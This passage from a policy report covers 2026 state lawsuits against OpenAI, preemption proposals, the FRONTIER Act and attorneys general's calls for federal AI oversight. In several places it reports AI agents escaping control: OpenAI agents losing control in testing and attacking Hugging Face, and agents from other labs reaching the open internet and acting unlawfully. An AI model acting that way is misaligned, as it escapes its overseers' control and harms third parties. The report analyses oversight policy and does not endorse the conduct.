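| Texas | 23 October | Deceptive practices, children's online safety |
| California | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

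Oregon also sued OpenAI over child safety, a day after California (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*). No court is known to have ruled on the merits of any of these claims.

Most of the states suing OpenAI had not signed the November letter. Of the first nine to sue, only Arizona, Idaho and Kansas had. Ken Paxton of Texas, who also had not signed, demanded more than most of the signers who sued. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to bar minors from ChatGPT and to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models. Republicans who would not contradict Trump over a ban were evidently willing to use state law against an AI company.

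### What a ban would have stopped

None of these suits is known to depend on a law written for AI, and Florida's ten counts do not. Texas relies on its deceptive-practices act and on a law about children's use of online services in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Levy and Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) both describe the eight October suits as making claims under consumer-protection law, and neither mentions an AI-specific statute.

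Most preemption proposals would spare states' older laws, at least in principle, which complicates the November letter's case against preemption. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee, had argued that states could lose their AI laws and still address the harms through older ones, and a year later attorneys general were trying to use older laws that way.

The cases against Meta also support Leading the Future's argument. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on the company under the state's Unfair Practices Act for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A judge added $567 million in August. That month Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures in a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. But 42 attorneys general had brought the settled cases in 2023. Consumer-protection suits usually follow the harm,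 and children kept using Instagram during the three years of litigation.

The letter's warning that a ban could interfere with existing law is better supported. OpenAI could have used either version of the 2025 ban to contest these suits, because the House text was loosely drafted and the Senate's compromise included a burden test. Even a losing argument of that kind takes time to defeat. The airlines won with a similar argument before any court decided whether their advertisements were deceptive.

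The risk would have depended on what a state asked a court to order. An order to stop calling ChatGPT safe for teenagers is much like an order to stop calling a toy safe for toddlers. An order not to build self-improving models has no equivalent for ordinary products. OpenAI could plausibly call that order, or Paxton's demand for an expert to approve new models, AI regulation by lawsuit. A savings clause might therefore protect an attorney general's right to sue but leave a court unsure which orders it could make.

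Such orders would also undercut the promise of one national rule. Texas wants to keep everyone under 18 off ChatGPT, while Florida asks for parental consent before OpenAI collects data from children under 13. If both won, OpenAI would have to treat a 15-year-old in Houston differently from one in Miami, even if Congress had abolished every state AI law. The states' claims differ less than the orders they seek. Paxton's petition repeats some of Uthmeier's accusations almost word for word, which is possible because the two states have similar consumer-protection laws.

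OpenAI may still defeat the suits. Platformer expects it to argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, that the people harmed were already in crisis, and that it has added strong safeguards over the past year. If judges accept those arguments, the case for laws written for chatbots becomes stronger, although a First Amendment ruling could also endanger some of those laws.

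### The problem of proof

Attorneys general have a good argument that general law is not enough. To win a deception case, they have to show that a company's public statements were misleading, and the evidence is usually inside the company. A law requiring developers to disclose their safety tests and incidents would give attorneys general some of that evidence before they sue.

In Florida's complaint, Uthmeier claims first-hand knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements. He pleads everything else "upon information and belief", the usual formula for allegations a plaintiff expects to support later. His account of what happened inside the company relies partly on news reports, including a *New Yorker* article based on more than a hundred interviews. He can demand internal documents as the case proceeds, provided the court doesn't dismiss it first.

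California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the safeguards on its experimental models before the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

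A disclosure law would also help with a weakness in deception law. Suppose a company advertises that it tests every chatbot for dangerous advice about suicide, and an attorney general sues because it does not. The company's easiest response is to delete the claim. An attorney general could still argue, as Florida does, that staying silent about a known danger misleads customers, but that is harder to prove than a false promise. If a statute required the company to publish its test results, the company would break the law by withholding them.

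This is the best support the cases offer for the letter's defence of AI-specific laws, but it doesn't support all of them, such as a ban on rent-setting software. And a federal disclosure rule would serve attorneys general just as well as a state one, provided they could see the results and use them in court.

California's experience suggests that such laws have to be well drafted. Its transparency law had required the largest developers to report safety incidents since January 2026, but in November Bonta was still complaining that he could not find out what had happened in most of OpenAI's incidents.

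## The FRONTIER Act and the call for federal rules in 2026

The bans that Congress considered in 2025 would have overridden state AI laws without requiring anything of AI companies. In 2026 some members of Congress began to propose that developers take on federal duties and that states give up part of their power in exchange. The attorneys general could not answer these proposals only by objecting to a ban without federal rules.

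### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendation that Trump had ordered in December. Its main request was that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted in Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The recommendation changed no law. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) told companies to prepare for state rules to overlap with any federal rules that followed.

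Alston & Bird counts seven recommendations, including one that Congress override state laws regulating AI development. Others concerned preventing censorship, setting up places to test AI systems and training workers, according to DLA Piper (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the White House wanted no new federal regulator and no state laws on developers' liability. This was more of a national policy than the 2025 bans had offered, but it required little of developers. Broadband Breakfast reported that EPIC, the civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

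The liability proposal was the greatest threat to attorneys general because, depending on its wording, it could have blocked claims such as negligence and defective design. Florida brought both claims against OpenAI less than three months later.

Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a bill, but Bloomberg Government wrote that a lack of consensus could doom it. Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned the five-year compromise in 2025, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act. It followed most of the White House's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, and it would have repealed Section 230.

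### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal on 4 June. Their 269-page Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Two more House members from each party backed it. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as a real compromise. Obernolte had supported the 2025 ban but now accepted substantial federal duties.

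*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sets out those duties. Large developers of the most advanced models would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and submit to outside audits. They could not punish employees who exposed wrongdoing. They would also have to hire a licensed private body to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, would license these bodies. Its authorised budget would be $100 million a year, up from an appropriation of $15 million.

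In return, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to the draft quoted by Mollenkamp. The ban would last three years, which Trahan's office said would force Congress to revisit the subject. State laws on how people use or sell AI products would remain, as would product-liability claims and general laws on civil rights, privacy and labour.

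Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" three state laws on advanced models: California's SB 53 (its transparency law), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would then owe similar duties under federal law, and state attorneys general would help enforce them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt all three state laws.

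The draft offered no real replacement for two other California laws. One requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The other, which the draft would have overridden in part, requires companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. Trahan's office wanted to spare start-ups and open-source developers the training-data rule, and proposed voluntary federal standards in place of the watermarking rule. On these two subjects, the draft would have had much the same effect as a three-year moratorium on state rules.

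Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" and told Roll Call that the draft takes the protection states already provide and "turns it into a federal ceiling". ARI had begun an advertising campaign against preemption in Trahan's home state that week. The Institute for Law & AI also opposed passing the draft as written, but said that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Industry and labour groups had their own objections, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

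House Democrats were also divided over whether to compromise with Republicans or hold out for broader regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that one of their leaders had undercut the draft and that a party panel was already considering which AI policies to take up if Democrats won the House in November.

### What the FRONTIER Act requires

On 23 July the same six members introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). That week OpenAI had admitted that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in the announcement that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

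The bill deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a particular kind of danger, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading human control. A case in which a chatbot encourages one teenager to commit suicide does not meet this definition, even if the company is clearly at fault.

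A company's duties depend on its size, and larger companies also owe everything required of smaller ones:

| Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department |
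| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess their precautions, with a report at least every six months |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

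Under the bill, state attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports and the large developers' regular summaries of risks from internal use. They could also sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. The incident reports would help with Rob Bonta's complaint that OpenAI would not give him details of every incident in which it lost control of its agents. The bill counts loss of control over an advanced model as a reportable incident, so Bonta could have received a report on each one that involved such a model.

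The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would limit the states' enforcement power by barring a state from suing over violations that the US attorney general was already pursuing in court. If the state sued first and the US attorney general followed, the court would have to pause the state's claims on those violations. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a case and settle it on lenient terms, leaving the state with nothing to pursue. The states' power would be narrower than the concurrent enforcement power that the attorneys general wanted in May 2025.

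### The three areas closed to the states

Section 9(b) of the bill bars states, cities and counties from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas. A state could not make a developer disclose how it handles catastrophic risks or how its models performed in tests for them, undergo an outside audit or certification concerned with those risks, or report safety or security incidents to the government. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no expiration date for the bar.

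The bar on state rules protects far more companies than the federal duties cover. A "developer" is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except companies that only deploy models. A company that trained a protein-design model with half the computing power that triggers the federal duties would not have to publish a federal safety report, and no state could require it to publish one about catastrophic risks.

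This gap could widen because the bill lets Commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, more of those models will fall outside the federal rules while remaining protected from state ones.

The provision on incident reports also covers more than its heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting", suggests. It applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", without requiring that the model be advanced or the incident catastrophic. If a state required chatbot companies to report conversations that preceded a user's suicide, a company could argue that section 9(b) forbade the requirement because such a report concerns a safety incident.

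Four savings clauses limit the bar. States could still enforce:

- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers;
- rules for businesses and people who use or deploy AI, provided that these rules put no substantive duties on developers in building or releasing models;
- laws protecting minors from harm caused by AI systems;
- rules for state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The clause on minors would probably preserve a duty to report the suicide of a 15-year-old user. The same duty for a 40-year-old user would be in doubt, because the law imposing it would apply specifically to AI and burden the developer.

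Most of the laws in the attorneys general's November 2025 letter would be safer than under the 2025 bans. Section 9(b) does not cover Utah's rule that a business must tell a customer who asks whether it is using AI, because the rule does not concern catastrophic risk. The same is true of New York's ban on shared rent-setting software, Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's training-data law, which the June draft would have overridden.

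The bill would also leave most of the state lawsuits against OpenAI intact, because they rely on general consumer-protection law. It might block one demand in the Texas suit. Ken Paxton wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models, and the bill would bar states from requiring outside approval, but only if the approval concerns catastrophic risk. Paxton could reply that he is enforcing a general law and protecting children, both of which the savings clauses allow.

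The Foundation for American Innovation supported the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed some of the changes but still opposed preemption. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, it also complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

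### Trahan's plan for a floor

When Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, she said it would give developers "a single, clear national standard". On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, she published a new outline that called for "floor preemption". Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Trahan had moved from a ceiling in three areas to something close to Bonta's demand for "a floor, not a ceiling". The election is an obvious explanation, because a Democrat about to join the majority has less need to offer preemption to win Republican votes. But her own party and ARI had been pressing her on preemption since June, so she might have changed her position anyway.

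The plan leaves open who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. A state might give them ten days but also require them to report less serious incidents. A court might have trouble deciding which law as a whole protects people more, but it could instead compare them duty by duty, applying the federal deadline to serious incidents and the state's rule to the rest. This second method preserves more state law but leaves companies with two sets of reports to file.

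### California's transparency law under each version

The June draft, for example, would have barred California for three years from enforcing the duties in SB 53 to publish safety practices and report incidents. Developers would have had similar duties under federal law, and Bonta could have helped enforce them. After that, California could have enforced its own law again unless Congress had extended the bar.

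The FRONTIER Act would block the same California duties indefinitely. The bill stops states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, which weakens any argument Bonta might make that the duties are not "new" because companies already have to meet them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office also names SB 53 as one of the laws the clause targets. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside all three areas.

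Under the floor version, California could keep every duty on developers that is stricter than federal law. It could also strengthen those duties, which neither of the other versions would allow.

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed strengthening California's AI safety rules with mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the plan includes compulsory outside oversight, a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

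| California rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Floor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing duties to publish safety practices and report incidents | Unenforceable for three years, with federal duties in their place | Unenforceable indefinitely, with federal duties in their place | Enforceable where stricter than federal law |
| Proposed outside oversight of developers | Barred for three years | Barred where it concerns catastrophic risk | Allowed if stricter |
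| Proposed cap on recursive self-improvement | Barred for three years | Not expressly barred | Probably allowed |

The FRONTIER Act would stop California from requiring a company to publish a report, but it does not mention the cap, because a limit on how a company may develop AI is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. This is odd, since the cap is a much heavier burden than the report. Newsom's emergency power might escape the bar for the same reason. The bill makes the Secretary of Commerce's orders the only way for federal officials to halt a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, but it does not say the same about state officials.

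Companies could dispute this reading by arguing that a state cap or shutdown order obstructs Congress's purposes, the ground on which Honda won the airbag case. But the sponsors say in their summary that they matched the preemption to the subjects the bill regulates, which would help California.

### The letter of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately and told it what the rules should include. They addressed the four party leaders in the House and Senate, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Many of these attorneys general had signed the joint letter of November 2025, which mainly asked Congress not to act.

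The July attack on Hugging Face had prompted the change. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their agents had also reached the open internet and acted dangerously and unlawfully. The signers blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for achieving its goal and may teach it to take reckless measures to do so.

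They also said they were trying to hold the leading AI companies to existing state laws, but admitted that their own powers were not enough and that "federal oversight is urgently needed to prevent future disasters". A deception suit can punish a company for what it told the public about its safeguards, but it is a poor way to prevent a model from escaping a test. One state also cannot easily set safety tests for the whole industry.

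The signers made five demands. The FRONTIER Act, which the House had already received, would meet some of them in part:

| Demand | What the FRONTIER Act offers |
|---|---|
| Expert federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks | A new Commerce Department official who sets minimum requirements and licenses assessors, although each assessor proposes its own benchmarks |
| A uniform government response to incidents, with public findings | Confidential reports to Commerce, and yearly anonymised summaries for Congress and the president from 2028 |
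| Experienced leaders who make safety decisions without regard to maximising profit | Assessors independent of the industry, but companies still decide unless Commerce issues an emergency order |
| International cooperation to slow AI's advance and prevent harmful superintelligence | Nothing |
| No preemption of state laws, and full state power to enforce federal ones | Preemption in three areas, and enforcement that gives way to the US attorney general |

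The last demand amounts to a federal floor with state enforcement. Bonta had taken this position alone in November 2025, and it goes beyond that month's joint letter, which opposed only broad preemption. Phil Weiser of Colorado also signed, although he had told Congress less than a year earlier that it should override the states "in most areas" if it passed strong rules. He may have changed his mind, or accepted a demand he did not fully agree with in order to support the rest.

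#### Who signed

Of the 26 jurisdictions on the Illinois list, 23 are also on the November 2025 list in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. Colorado, Oklahoma and Virginia were new. Jay Jones, a Democrat, had since replaced Jason Miyares as Virginia's attorney general.

None of the 11 Republicans who signed in November 2025 signed in September 2026, and neither did the US Virgin Islands or the Northern Mariana Islands. The signers, who called themselves a bipartisan coalition, were 24 Democrats, the independent from American Samoa and only one Republican, Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. Their total of 26 was ten short of the 36 needed to make a letter NAAG policy.

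In August, fifteen of the Republicans had written to Sam Altman about the attack. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* quotes their promise of "decisive action to protect our citizens". They had gone to the company and relied on their own powers, whereas the September signers asked for federal regulation and international limits on the pace of AI. Raúl Labrador of Idaho had objected on principle to federal control of the states, and others may have disliked the idea of slowing American companies. The November 2025 coalition could hold together because its members only had to agree to oppose a federal ban on state AI laws.

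ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) gave a lower figure for the same letter. According to the article, 23 states signed, along with the District of Columbia and American Samoa, for a total of 25. But its list names 23 states "in addition to New York", which the headline left out, so the correct count is 24 states, or 26 signatories with the District and American Samoa.

### Congress in December 2026

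Smith (2026) reports in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats won the midterm elections and are set to hold both chambers of Congress from January. Smith predicts that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Trahan will have to introduce a new bill. Her floor version should do better in a Democratic House than the July bill would have, but the party's majorities will not be enough to make it law. Bills still generally need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has demanded a single national standard since 2025, could veto one that let California go further. Obernolte's support is also less secure, because a floor would remove the uniform rules he had sought from the start.

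Republicans have a reason to try for preemption before January, while they still control both chambers, and the new defence bill would be one way to do it. It is unclear whether the bill contains a preemption clause, but some evidence suggests it does not. When Broadband Breakfast reviewed the main federal attempts of the past year on 29 November, it listed the executive order, the March framework and the FTC's proposed statement, but not the defence bill. It expected the new House to take up the question in January. This evidence is not conclusive, because in 2025 Steve Scalise revealed his plan only three weeks before negotiators released the final text.

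In a separate debate over children's online safety, 44 attorneys general opposed the KIDS Act in May 2026 because it would have broadly overridden state laws on online harm to minors. The Oklahoma Attorney General's *Drummond encourages Congress to support stronger online protections for children* (2026) lists laws on AI chatbots among those at risk. The attorneys general asked Congress to pass a bill with meaningful safety requirements instead.

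On 4 November, the day after the midterms, the National Association of Attorneys General announced another letter under the title "45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online". The title does not mention preemption, and the letter does not show opposition to the FRONTIER Act, which spares state laws protecting minors. But preemption was the signers' main complaint about the KIDS Act, so most of them probably still oppose a children's safety law that would displace their own. A federal bill to protect children might reunite the attorneys general, since 45 signed this letter and only 26 signed one about controlling how companies develop AI.
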